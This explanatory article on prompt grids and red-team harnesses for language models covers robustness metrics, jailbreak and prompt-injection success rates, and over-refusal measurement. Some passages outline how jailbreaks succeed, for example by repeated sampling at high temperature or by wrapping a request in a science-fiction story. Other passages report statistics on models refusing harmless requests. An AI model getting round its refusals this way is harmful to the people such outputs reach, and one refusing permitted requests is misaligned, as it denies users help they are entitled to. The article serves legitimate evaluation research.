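# Prompt Grids and Red-Team Test Harnesses: Measuring Whether a Language Model's Behaviour Survives Rewording

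## What a prompt grid is and why one prompt is not enough

In a prompt grid, a tester asks a language model for the same thing in different words and formats, and records each time whether the model did what it should. Each row is a question or request, and each column is a way of wording it. Testers vary the wording because a model may answer a question correctly and then get it wrong after a trivial change of phrase. It may also refuse a dangerous request and then comply when the request is reworded. A test with one prompt per question, the usual form of a benchmark, cannot detect either failure.

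### The parts of the test

A prompt is the text given to a model. In a chat product, it normally consists of a system prompt, which holds standing instructions from whoever runs the product, followed by the user's message. A template is a prompt with a gap in it. For example, a program can turn "Write a word that does not contain the letter ___" into 26 prompts by filling the gap with each letter of the alphabet.

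Models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. A model writes its answer one token at a time, choosing each at random from the likely next tokens, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely ones. At temperature zero, the model should give the same answer every time. In practice it often doesn't, partly because providers process requests in batches, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union.

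Testers reach most commercial models through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another, and they usually pay per token. Anybody can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. In both cases, a harness builds the prompts, sends them to the model, stores the answers and scores them. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes this evaluation harness from an agent harness, the software that lets a model call tools and act.

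A judge scores each answer. For a multiple-choice question, the judge can be a simple rule that compares the model's letter with the right one. For free text, it is a person or a second language model with written criteria. In a safety test, the judge often has to recognise a refusal, an answer in which the model declines to do what the user asked. Such tests are part of red teaming, the practice of testing a system by trying to make it behave badly.

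In a prompt grid, an item is one underlying question or request, however it is worded. A variant is one wording or format of that item that should preserve its meaning, and a cell is one item in one variant. A repeat is another answer from the same model to exactly the same prompt with the same settings. Terms vary across the field. An item is a "task" in Anthropic's guide and a "test item" in the International Network's, and a single attempt is a "trial" in both.

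### Reading a small grid

Suppose a tester puts three questions to a model in four wordings, takes one answer per cell, and gets the following (invented) results.

| Item | Plain question | Polite request | With a typo | In capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 15% of 80 | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Is 91 a prime number? | pass | pass | fail | fail |
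| **Score** | **3 of 3** | **2 of 3** | **2 of 3** | **2 of 3** |

The model passed 9 of 12 cells, an average of 75%. The spread is the gap between its best column (100%) and its worst (67%), which is 33 percentage points. The worst-case score counts an item as passed only if the model passed every variant of it. Only the Australian question qualifies, so the score is 1 of 3, or 33%.

A tester who had used only the plain question would have reported 100%. The worst-case score is lower than the score of any single column because the model failed on different items with the polite request and the typo. Those two wordings look equally hard at 2 of 3, and the column scores don't show that the model failed on arithmetic in one and on primes in the other.

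None of the three figures is the true one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends mean accuracy for measuring typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk.

With one answer per cell, the table also cannot show whether the typo caused the failure on 91 or whether the model would sometimes miss that question in any wording. Chance alone lowers a worst-case score. Anthropic gives the example of a system that succeeds 75% of the time, which passes three identical attempts in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). The grid includes repeats for this reason.

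### Right answers and refusals

The table above shows a capability test, which measures whether a model still answers correctly when the prompt is reworded. A safety test measures whether the model still refuses, and it can use the same grid with harmful requests as the items and "pass" meaning that the model refused.

On that reading, three of the twelve attempts got through, so the attack success rate (the share of attempts that produced the unwanted behaviour) is 25%. But two of the three harmful requests got through in at least one wording. Someone who wants the harmful answer can try all four wordings, so for this person the model refuses only one request in three. An ordinary user with an arithmetic question tries one or two wordings, so the average describes that user's experience fairly well.

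A useless model can also look good in either use, for different reasons. On a capability test, a model that gets every question wrong has a spread of zero, but its low average shows that it is failing. If a model refuses everything, it gets a perfect score on a grid of harmful requests, and no figure from that grid shows that it refuses harmless requests too. The tester has to add harmless requests and count over-refusals, which are refusals of requests the model should have helped with.

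There is less agreed guidance on safety testing. In a January 2026 notice seeking comments on its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards institute NIST described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". The International Network's guide, which followed in July, does not cover red-team testing, including automated tests of refusal.

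### From software testing to language models

The idea of checking a system by rewording its input is older than language models. Software testers often can't tell whether an output is correct, a problem they call lacking an oracle. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed running the program again on a related input and checking whether the two outputs are consistent. Suppose a program reports that the shortest route between two points in a large network has length 34. Confirming that figure would mean solving the problem again, but the tester can swap the start and the end and rerun the program. If every link works in both directions, the length must again be 34. A different length proves that the program has a bug, even if nobody knows the right length, but a matching length proves much less, since the program may have made the same mistake twice.

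Chen and colleagues also pointed out that the swap doesn't work where links run only one way. The test requires a guarantee that the two inputs should produce the same output. We can prove this mathematically for routes, but we have no comparable proof for two English sentences. Somebody has to decide that "lacks the letter e" and "excludes the letter e" ask for the same thing, and the quality of a grid depends on those decisions.

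Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought the method to language software with a tool named CheckList. One of its three test types, the invariance test, alters an input in a way that should not affect the prediction and counts any change in the prediction as a failure. They ran it on tweets to airlines, using commercial services that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. Swapping two neighbouring letters changed the prediction in 5.6% of cases for Microsoft's service, 10.2% for Google's and 10.4% for Amazon's. Replacing one place name with another changed Google's prediction in 20.8% of cases. The tweets needed no labels, because the test compares the system's predictions with each other.

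CheckList also showed that a model can score well on a benchmark and still fail when questions are reworded. A version of BERT, an early Google language model, was 91% accurate at spotting duplicate questions on the standard dataset. When Ribeiro and colleagues gave it a question and a paraphrase, it failed to recognise the pair as duplicates 69% of the time. Testers have since continued to borrow methods from software engineering. For example, *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak and colleagues, 2025) applies software testing to in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt.

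A prompt grid for capability adds an answer key to the invariance test. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every wording passes the invariance test but fails every cell of the grid.

### How much one wording can mislead

The systems CheckList tested each had one fixed job. Chat models take instructions, so testers could vary the instruction too. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues tried this on a large scale in *State of What Art?* (2024). They had a language model rewrite the instructions for 25 tasks, checked the results by hand, and kept an average of 175 to 240 wordings per task, depending on the benchmark. They then ran up to 16 open models on 100 sampled inputs for each wording.

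In one group of simple language tasks, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in the prompt lowered the average accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points but raised that of Flan-T5-XL, a larger version of the same Google model, by 46. On one harder task, a model that ranked first under one wording ranked ninth of eleven under another, though this was the pair of wordings whose rankings differed most.

Not every word matters this much. Changing "create" to "generate" moved 12 of the 16 models by 3 points or less. But a tester with a single prompt can't tell beforehand which edits will do harm, and an edit that barely affects one model may ruin another's results.

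Those models were small and are now old, but larger and newer ones are still sensitive to changes in the prompt. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including two commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. For each kind of change, they took the most damaging version and averaged the loss over the benchmarks. Word-level changes such as typos and stray spaces lowered Opus 4.5's score by about 6.5 points and GPT-5's by about 9.3. Paraphrases by another language model lowered Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points and GPT-5's by 5.7. The changes also affected models so unevenly that a single change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

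These numbers should be read with some caution because GPT-5 ran with its internal reasoning at the minimum setting, and the harness took only one answer per cell, so part of each loss may be chance. Still, the gap between 6.5 and 0.4 for Opus 4.5 matters to anyone reading a robustness figure. Two testers could both report "robustness to rewording" in good faith, even though the one who used machine-written paraphrases would have found that wording hardly affected the model and the one who used typos would have found a clear weakness.

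### A grid of 6,000 answers

Take as a standing example a grid with 100 items, 12 variants and 5 repeats. The original wording counts as one of the 12, so the tester has to produce 11 others for each item. As a capability test the items are questions with known answers; as a safety test they are requests that the model ought to refuse. The size follows by multiplication:

100 items × 12 variants = 1,200 cells

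1,200 cells × 5 repeats = 6,000 answers per model

A plain benchmark run over the same items, with one wording and one answer each, requires 100 answers. The grid requires 6,000, which is 60 times as many, and if a second language model judges each answer once, scoring takes another 6,000 calls. Testing four models requires 24,000 answers.

How many of the 6,000 answers a tester can use depends on what is being measured. The score for one variant uses 500 answers (100 items, 5 repeats each), and the record for one item uses 60. A single cell has only 5, which is enough to show that a model sometimes passes and sometimes fails on an identical prompt, but too few to estimate precisely how often.

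Five answers per cell also create a problem that the three-item table did not have, since each of its cells was either a pass or a fail. A model may now refuse a harmful request three times and comply twice when given exactly the same prompt. The tester has to decide whether that cell counts as a pass before calculating a worst-case score.

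## Choosing what the robustness figure measures

A cell with three refusals and two compliances can count as a fail, because the model complied at least once, or as a pass, because it mostly refused. Suppose a model complies with every harmful request 2% of the time, at random and regardless of wording. If a single compliance fails a cell, an item passes only when all 60 of its answers are refusals, which happens for about 30 of the 100 items. If a cell fails only when a majority of its five answers are compliances, fewer than one cell in 10,000 fails, so practically every item passes. Two testers could therefore report worst-case scores of about 30% and 100% from the same 6,000 answers.

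Neither tester would have made a mistake in arithmetic. They would have measured different things and called both of them robustness.

### Five ways to summarise a grid

In the formulas, p(i, v) is the pass rate of item i in variant v, meaning the share of its repeats that passed. S(v) is the score of variant v, which is the average of p(i, v) over all items.

| Summary | Formula | Proper use |
|---|---|---|
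| Mean over variants | average of S(v) over all variants | what a typical user will experience |
| Spread | highest S(v) − lowest S(v) | how far a score from a single prompt could be off |
| Best score | highest S(v) | an application whose developer picks one template and keeps it |
| Worst-case score | share of items with p(i, v) = 1 in every variant | cases where one failure does the harm |
| Chance of at least one failure in k tries | 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, if each try fails independently with chance p | a user or attacker who can ask again |

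Four of these figures drift as the test grows. With the items fixed, an extra variant can widen the spread, raise the best score or lower the worst-case score, but it can never do the reverse. The chance of at least one failure goes up with every try. A spread over 12 wordings is therefore not comparable with a spread over 50, even for the same model. The mean has no built-in drift, but it treats all variants as equally common. In a grid with one plain wording and eleven kinds of typo, the typos get eleven-twelfths of the weight.

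The score also depends on whether the tester looks for the worst wording before or after averaging over items. Suppose each of 12 wordings gets a harmful answer on five of the 100 items, and no two wordings succeed on the same item. Every wording scores 95%, so the spread is zero. Yet 60 items failed in some wording, so the worst-case score is 40%.

The gap between a model's scores on the best and worst wordings can be very large. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) tested Meta's Llama-2-70B-chat on a scale where 0.5 means parity with a reference model. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 0.549 on the best of several equivalent wordings and 0.094 on the worst.

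### Which summary suits which reader

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the metric should depend on the purpose of the evaluation, rather than being the same for everyone. They define three metrics for capability tests.

Maximum performance (MaxP) is the best score in the table above. The authors recommend it to developers who are building a model into one application, such as a classifier for the tone of news articles. The developer writes the template and users never see it, so the model's results on other templates don't matter. The best score from 200 templates on a small sample is partly due to luck, so the authors advise checking the winning template on fresh samples.

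Average performance (AvgP) is the mean over variants. They would like companies that release new models to report it as standard practice.

The third metric is for someone choosing a model for a platform with many uses, such as a general chatbot where users write their own prompts. It combines the other two:

Saturation = 1 − (MaxP − AvgP)

Combined Performance Score = Saturation × MaxP

On a task that asked for rhyming words, two open models, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B, tied for first among 16 models on MaxP, at 0.74, but their averages were only 0.17 and 0.15. Either would have been a good choice for a developer with time to search for a good template, but a person typing their own request would have got a wrong answer about five times in six. The models' combined scores are 0.32 and 0.30.

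The combined score has a weakness in the chatbot case it is meant for. A model that scores 50% in every wording gets 0.50. A model that averages 50% but peaks at 90% gets 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and ranks higher, although chatbot users don't know which wording produces the peak. Reporting MaxP and AvgP side by side avoids the problem. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, adopted all three metrics.

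Benchmark makers have a harder choice than either kind of developer, because people with all these purposes read the same ranking. A model's score on the original wording is not a reliable guide to its average or best score across paraphrases. When Mizrahi and colleagues tested four OpenAI models, the original instructions beat the estimated average over paraphrases in 72.5% of cases, and by 21 points on average for davinci. But they also found paraphrases that raised another of the four above 90% on eight of ten tasks. Among the 16 open models, the top three under the original wording differed from both the top three by average score and the top three by maximum score on the vast majority of tasks. If benchmark makers publish the result for every cell, readers can calculate the summary they need.

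None of the three metrics measures worst-case performance. That is reasonable for a task about rhyming words, where a wrong answer does little harm, but a safety tester most wants to know how the model behaves in the worst case.

### One try against many

A model that fails 2% of the time passes k independent tries in a row with probability 0.98ᵏ, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98ᵏ. With 12 variants, that chance is 22% for one answer per variant (12 tries) and 70% for five answers per variant (60 tries).

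Two accurate reports on this model could therefore give figures that differ more than threefold, and both might describe their figure as "the share of harmful requests that got through in at least one attempt". A third report, based on single answers, would give 2%.

The formula assumes that every request has the same 2% chance of failure, which isn't true of real models. A model that always complies with two of the 100 requests and never with the other 98 also has a 2% failure rate on a single try, but its rate is still 2% after 60 tries. When requests differ in difficulty, the true figure after 60 tries lies somewhere between 2% and the formula's result, and the single-try rate alone isn't enough to calculate it.

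Published figures on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, show the size of the discrepancy. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates from the security firm Gray Swan for 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives rates for newer models for 1 and 15 attempts. The fourth column of the table below applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

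| Target | One try | Tries allowed | Formula predicts | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

The formula is close at ten tries but badly wrong at a hundred, as we would expect if some attacks nearly always fail however often the attacker repeats them. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore gives each request its own success probability, drawn from a Beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1). A tester who can't run 100 tries can estimate the curve from fewer and extrapolate, but must assume that a Beta distribution fits.

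The newer figures are also easy to mismatch. Attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts, and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with one. With 15 attempts at each model, they succeeded ten times as often against Sol, but the models look similar if 2.0% and 3.1% are compared without the number of attempts.

Some testers need to measure whether an attack is dependable. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what it would otherwise refuse), counts a request as broken only if all k attempts succeed, so the success rate falls as k grows. A jailbreak that works 80% of the time has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, but only a 33% chance of succeeding all five times. The at-least-once figure matters to a defender worried about a single leak.

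### What an attack success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) approaches the same problem through medical trials. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one, those percentages describe the people in the trial. We care about them because they estimate survival rates in a wider population of patients. We would also reject a comparison of two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other, however many patients took part.

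An attack success rate is likewise an estimate, they argue, and the quantity behind it is the probability that an attack succeeds. That probability has no definite value until somebody writes down a threat model with three parts:

- the success criterion, which defines the answers that count as undesirable;
- the distribution of goals, meaning the population of harmful requests that the test items stand for;
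- the conditions, such as what the attacker knows, what access they have and how many attempts they get.

From this they derive two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each reported rate accurately measures its underlying probability.

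Their main example of incoherence comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. GCG searches for a string of odd characters to add to the request. Generation Exploitation, the paper's own method, leaves the request unchanged and varies sampling settings such as temperature. The paper reported success rates of 0.31 for GCG and 0.89 for Generation Exploitation. But GCG got one answer per request at the end of its search, while Generation Exploitation got eight answers at each of 49 settings and kept the most promising of the 392. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

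To find out how much the settings had contributed, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 answers to each of the same 100 harmful requests at each of the 49 settings, or 240,100 answers per model. On the 13B model, the success rate of a single answer stayed at about 0.2 at nearly every setting and changed only at the highest temperatures. (It rose more on the 7B version.) The share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose steadily with temperature.

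They found the reason by looking at individual requests. A higher temperature lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above. These changes cancelled out in the average but not over 49 tries, because a request at exactly zero never succeeds, while one at 3% succeeds at least once about 78% of the time. The higher figure came from counting a request as a success if any of its many answers succeeded, not from the settings making a typical answer more dangerous.

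In a second experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues used 160 requests from a comparison of 17 jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues, who had counted a success for a jailbreak if any of about 50 attempts worked. Chu and colleagues had tried the plain request only once, as a baseline, and it scored 0.31 on Llama 2 7B Chat. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave it 50 attempts at temperature 2.0, it scored 0.83. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had scored 0.88, and most of the others had scored below 0.6. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges, but a jailbreak has no demonstrated effect if it does no better than 50 attempts at the plain request.

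Temperature 2.0 is far higher than most people use, so it is unclear whether repetition works as well at ordinary settings. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested this at 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open-weight models at home. They sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. None succeeded with one answer each, but when the team sampled 100 answers per request, a judge model counted a success on 50% of the requests, and an informal reading by hand put the share at about 42%. The team tested one small, old model and did not repeat the run, so the percentages won't transfer to current systems. The experiment does show that a model with a perfect refusal score from single answers can still comply with about half of the same requests when they are repeated.

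The number of tries can even decide which attack looks stronger. On Vicuna, another small open model, Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that wraps the request in a science-fiction story with one that keeps rephrasing it. The story attack scored 32% with one answer per request, and the rephrasing attack scored 64% with up to 25. When both were allowed at most five answers, the story attack scored 66% and the rephrasing attack 16%. The second comparison also cut the rephrasing attack's starting points from five to one, so the limit on answers may not explain the whole reversal. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting the success rate against the number of attempts, and allowing the unaltered request as many attempts as any attack.

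Equal budgets ensure coherence but not validity. Several of Chu and colleagues' supposedly harmful requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten items on political activities against the OpenAI policy they were meant to violate. They found that answering one would clearly violate the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A model that answers a harmless request gets a bad score for behaving properly. The judge can also make errors, and if it errs more often on one model's answers than on another's, two equally safe models will get different scores.

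They also warn against comparing results across categories of harm. A model may look weaker on adult content than on hate speech only because the test has easy items for one and hard items for the other. None of this affects red teaming that looks for examples of bad behaviour without estimating a rate, since one real example proves that a failure is possible.

In the 6,000-answer grid, the threat model might be an anonymous API user who has one of 100 harmful goals, knows 12 ways to phrase it and will try each phrasing five times. The summary that fits this user is the share of requests that get at least one compliant answer in 60 attempts. For people who ask once and give up, the right summary is the mean compliance rate. The grid doesn't represent an attacker who reads each refusal and rewrites the request. The tester should write down the threat model and the matching summary before the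 run, because a tester who sees all five summaries first can pick the most flattering one.

### A matching score on harmless requests

A model that refuses everything does perfectly on all of these safety figures, so the grid needs harmless requests too, and the tester has to choose them with care. Requests for a soup recipe are too easy for this purpose. The useful ones resemble harmful requests on the surface, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is a question about stopping a computer program. The tester then reports two rates:

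Over-refusal rate = harmless requests refused ÷ all harmless requests

Harmful compliance rate = harmful requests given an unsafe answer ÷ all harmful requests

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often 21 open-weight models refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones, and found almost no correlation between the two rates (r = −0.03). On one benchmark, DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% of harmless requests and complied with 29.71% of harmful ones, while Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% and complied with 0.30%. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both, at 0.80% and 0.16%. Airavata, a model from India, refused 40.70% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.70% of harmful ones, so it could have looked cautious in a test that counted only refusals.

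Developers of leading models now publish the two rates together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports tests with harmful and harmless requests covering the same 16 policy areas and seven languages. Through the API with no system prompt, 96.34% of the responses to harmful requests were harmless, and the model refused 0.09% of harmless requests. In the company's consumer product, which adds a system prompt with safety instructions, the figures were 98.54% and 0.47%. The API results also include answers given without the model's internal reasoning, so the system prompt may not account for the whole difference. A reader who saw only the results for harmful requests would have missed the increase in refusals of harmless ones. Anthropic also reported that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 5, refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but refused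 harmless ones more often too.

Some researchers merge the two rates. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses the F1 score, which treats refusal as a detector of harmful requests. Recall is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, precision is the share of its refusals that were for harmful requests, and F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Unlike the two separate rates, precision depends on how many items of each kind the tester included, so F1 does too. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless items, a model that refuses everything gets an F1 of 0.67. With 100 harmful and 20 harmless items, the same model gets 0.91.

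The harmless items need rewording as well. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that the usual over-refusal benchmarks test each prompt by itself, so they can measure how often a model refuses harmless requests but cannot detect when it accepts a request and then refuses a paraphrase of it. The harmless and harmful items should also use the same variants. If a model refuses anything in capital letters, it will score very well on harmful requests in capitals, and only the harmless items in capitals will show that it was reacting to the capitals.

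Harmless and harmful items can need different summary figures even when they share the same variants. The mean is usually right for harmless items, because a person who gets a refusal can reword the question, though with some annoyance. Harmful items may call for the worst case. Adding 100 harmless items, with the same 12 variants and 5 repeats, brings the grid to 12,000 answers per model.

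## Writing the variants and checking that they mean the same

A worst-case score is reliable only if all 12 wordings of an item mean the same thing. If one wording of a harmful request has turned into a harmless question, the item can fail even though the model behaved properly. Each item has 11 new wordings, so if 1% of the new wordings are faulty, about 10 of the 100 items will contain at least one (1 − 0.99¹¹ ≈ 0.10), and the worst-case score could be up to 10 points too low.

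### What a tester can vary

The table lists the main dimensions of a prompt, using the question "Which planet is the largest? A) Saturn B) Jupiter C) Neptune".

| Dimension | Example of a change | How the meaning can slip |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | "Which planet is teh largest?" | The error hits a word the question needs ("latest") |
| Format | A), B), C) become 1., 2., 3. | The instruction still asks for a letter |
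| Option order | Jupiter moves from B to A | An option like "both of the above" now points elsewhere |
| Wording of the instruction | "Answer with one letter" becomes "Give only the letter" | The new instruction allows an explanation |
| Wording of the item | "largest" becomes "biggest" | "greatest" could mean something else |
| Tone and persona | "Hi! I teach ten-year-olds. Could you tell me..." | The persona gives a reason to answer differently |
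| Language or dialect | The question in French | The translation is vaguer or easier |
| System prompt | "You are a helpful assistant" becomes "You help users with questions" | The new prompt adds a rule |

Even tiny edits can change answers. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) found that a single space at the start or end of the prompt changed more than 500 of ChatGPT's 11,000 answers, and that specifying an output format changed at least 10% of them. (A changed answer can be better or worse, so these are not losses of accuracy.)

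Results for one kind of rewording don't carry over to the others, so *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* (2026) separates changes into three families. The first, "social register", covers politeness, directness, greetings, hedging, thanks and unfriendly framing. The second is surface noise, such as irregular spacing, and the third is restructuring, such as turning a question into a command.

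Wording can be further divided into vocabulary and grammar. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions of three benchmarks, once by substituting synonyms and once by changing the sentence structure but keeping the words, and ran 23 models on them. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, synonyms lowered scores by an average of 7.72 points and restructuring by only 1.64.

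Part of that larger loss may come from bad synonyms. In one example from Kostić and colleagues, the correct answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow is "Hierarchy of needs", which the rewriting model changed to "Ladder of necessities" despite instructions to preserve technical terms. The original phrase is the name of Maslow's theory, so the new item tests whether a model can recognise a garbled name.

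A persona or system prompt counts as a variant only if the model should behave the same way with and without it, and testers need to decide this before adding it to a grid. A nurse who asks about the maximum dose of a drug may deserve a fuller answer than an anonymous stranger, in which case the persona changes the request. A system prompt that adds a safety rule changes the product under test.

### One change at a time, every combination, or a sample

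Suppose a tester has four instructions, three formats, two option orders and two personas. Crossing them all gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 prompts per item. Changing one dimension at a time gives only 8: a baseline, three prompts with other instructions, two with other formats, one with the other option order and one with the other persona.

The 8 prompts are quick to run and easy to interpret, since only one change in wording could explain any difference from the baseline. But they can't show interactions, where the effect of one change depends on another. A model might score 90% on the baseline, 88% with the second persona and 87% with the third format. If the effects added up, the two changes together would give 85%. The real score could be 60%, but the tester wouldn't know, because none of the 8 prompts contains both changes.

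Research on prompt formats suggests that small edits to a prompt can have unpredictable effects. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) built chains of three formats, each one small edit away from the last, and measured accuracy for each format. If small edits had regular effects, accuracy would often rise twice or fall twice. It did so in 32.4% of chains for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for other tasks, close to the 33.3% expected if the three scores were in random order. The effect of the first edit was therefore practically no help in predicting the effect of the second.

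Full crossing captures interactions and is practical when each dimension has few settings. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) crossed two system prompts with four manipulative styles of user message, each present or absent, for 2 × 2⁴ = 32 prompts on one fixed set of tasks. The analyst finds the average effect of one style by comparing the 16 prompts that contain it with the 16 that don't, so every prompt contributes to every comparison.

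The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable, though. *HPSS* (2025), which searches for good prompts for judge models, uses eight prompt features that give 12,960 combinations. Testing each combination on 100 items with 5 repeats would require 6.48 million answers.

So testers with more than a few dimensions have to sample. They can draw combinations at random or pick them so that the settings balance. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) shows how the second option works, although it is about training small models, not prompting them. It uses five on/off switches and runs the 16 of 32 combinations that have an odd number switched on. Each switch is on in half the runs, and the four on/off combinations of any two switches appear equally often. The 16 runs are enough to separate the effects of single switches and of pairs, but only if effects that need three or more switches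 are small, because the effect of any pair is mixed up with the joint effect of the other three switches.

*TCARD* (2026) samples much more thinly. It has 15 optional pieces of prompt, such as a role or a request to check the answer, and uses exactly three at a time. Each design runs 21 of the 455 possible combinations, always on the same 200 maths problems. Since 15 pieces form 105 pairs, 21 runs are too few to measure every interaction between two pieces, but they can show which single pieces deserve a closer look. To analyse the results, a tester can fit a regression in which each coefficient estimates how much one piece adds to the score, as *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) does.

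The standing grid has room for 12 of the 48 prompts. A good choice is to use all 12 combinations of the four instructions and three formats, with each option order and each persona assigned to six of them. A random draw of 12 also gives a fair estimate of the mean over all 48, but it might include one instruction five times and another not at all. Either way, the spread over 12 prompts will usually be narrower than over all 48. Sclar and colleagues expected that going from 10 random formats to 20 would widen the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks.

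Testing one edit at a time is still the better way to find out which edit does harm by itself. But it gives poor evidence that a model is robust to rewording in general, because real users change several things at once.

### Formats by rule: FormatSpread

Testers can produce variants using rules, templates or a language model, or by collecting the phrasing of real users. Rules and templates are the least likely to change the meaning. A program that swaps two letters or replaces a colon with a dash makes the same change every time, and anyone can repeat it.

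FormatSpread, Sclar and colleagues' tool, applies this idea to formats. It describes a prompt as a series of fields such as "Passage: (text)" and "Answer: (text)". Each field has a label, a separator and a slot for the text, and lists of options also have a numbering style. The user supplies the permitted separators, spacings, capitalisations and numbering styles, and the program combines them. Two formats count as equivalent only if they have the same structure and the same labels. To guarantee equivalence, Sclar and colleagues chose not to let the program replace a label such as "Passage" with a synonym. They also added rules against layouts that nobody would write. If the options change from letters to Roman numerals, the program changes any mention of them in the instruction.

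One study drew 10 formats at random for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The median spread in accuracy across formats was 7.5 points, and for Llama-2-13B it reached 76 points on one task. In another case, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

Running 320 formats on 1,000 questions would take 320,000 answers, so to cover more than 10 formats, FormatSpread searches for the best and worst. It tries formats on small batches of questions, keeps a running estimate of each format's accuracy, and gives the next batch to a format that looks likely to be the best. After using half its allotted answers, it starts looking for the worst. With 51,200 answers, it came within 1 point of the true spread, while dividing the same number of answers equally among the formats came within 4. The method is useful for measuring the spread but bad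 for estimating the mean, because middling formats get few answers.

A tester also cannot find the worst format on one model and use it as a stress test for the rest. When one of Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B beat the other by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that a different format would reverse the result by at least as much. These are 2023 models, and the prompts included worked examples laid out in the format under test, which few chat users write. The sizes of the spreads are therefore out of date, but the technique still works on any model, including those available only through an API.

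### Paraphrases that resemble real users: AUGMENT

A language model can produce the different ways people phrase a request, which rules can't. Testers often just ask one for paraphrases, but some specify a style. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each instruction using five strategies, one of which changes the tone to, for example, legal, academic or casual.

Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Say It Another Way*, argue that free paraphrasing gives a poor picture of real users. They found that most paraphrases models wrote without further guidance were synonym swaps or more formal versions, and hardly any changed only a preposition. Their method, AUGMENT, makes one of five defined kinds of change at a time: other prepositions, synonyms, a switch between active and passive voice, formal style, or African American English. Privacy rules make logs of real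 conversations hard to get, so they took these kinds from linguistic studies of how people vary their language, which makes the link to actual users indirect.

They had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 write up to five paraphrases of each sentence, best first. The sentences came from BBQ, a benchmark that describes two people and checks whether a model falls back on a stereotype when asked about them. Human annotators then judged 4,452 paraphrases on whether the paraphrasing model had made the requested change and no other, whether the meaning was the same, and whether a real user might write the sentence. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for GPT-4o and the second for DeepSeek.

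| Kind of paraphrase | Valid on all three criteria | Agreement between annotators (κ) | Precision of the automatic filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal style | 92% / 89% | 0.79 / 0.75 | 93% |
| Prepositions | 82% / 65% | 0.76 / 0.92 | 89% |
| African American English | 72% / 76% | 0.45 / 0.59 | 83% |
| Synonyms | 77% / 62% | 0.23 / 0.16 | 67% |
| Active or passive voice | 33% / 39% | 0.51 / 0.33 | 43% |

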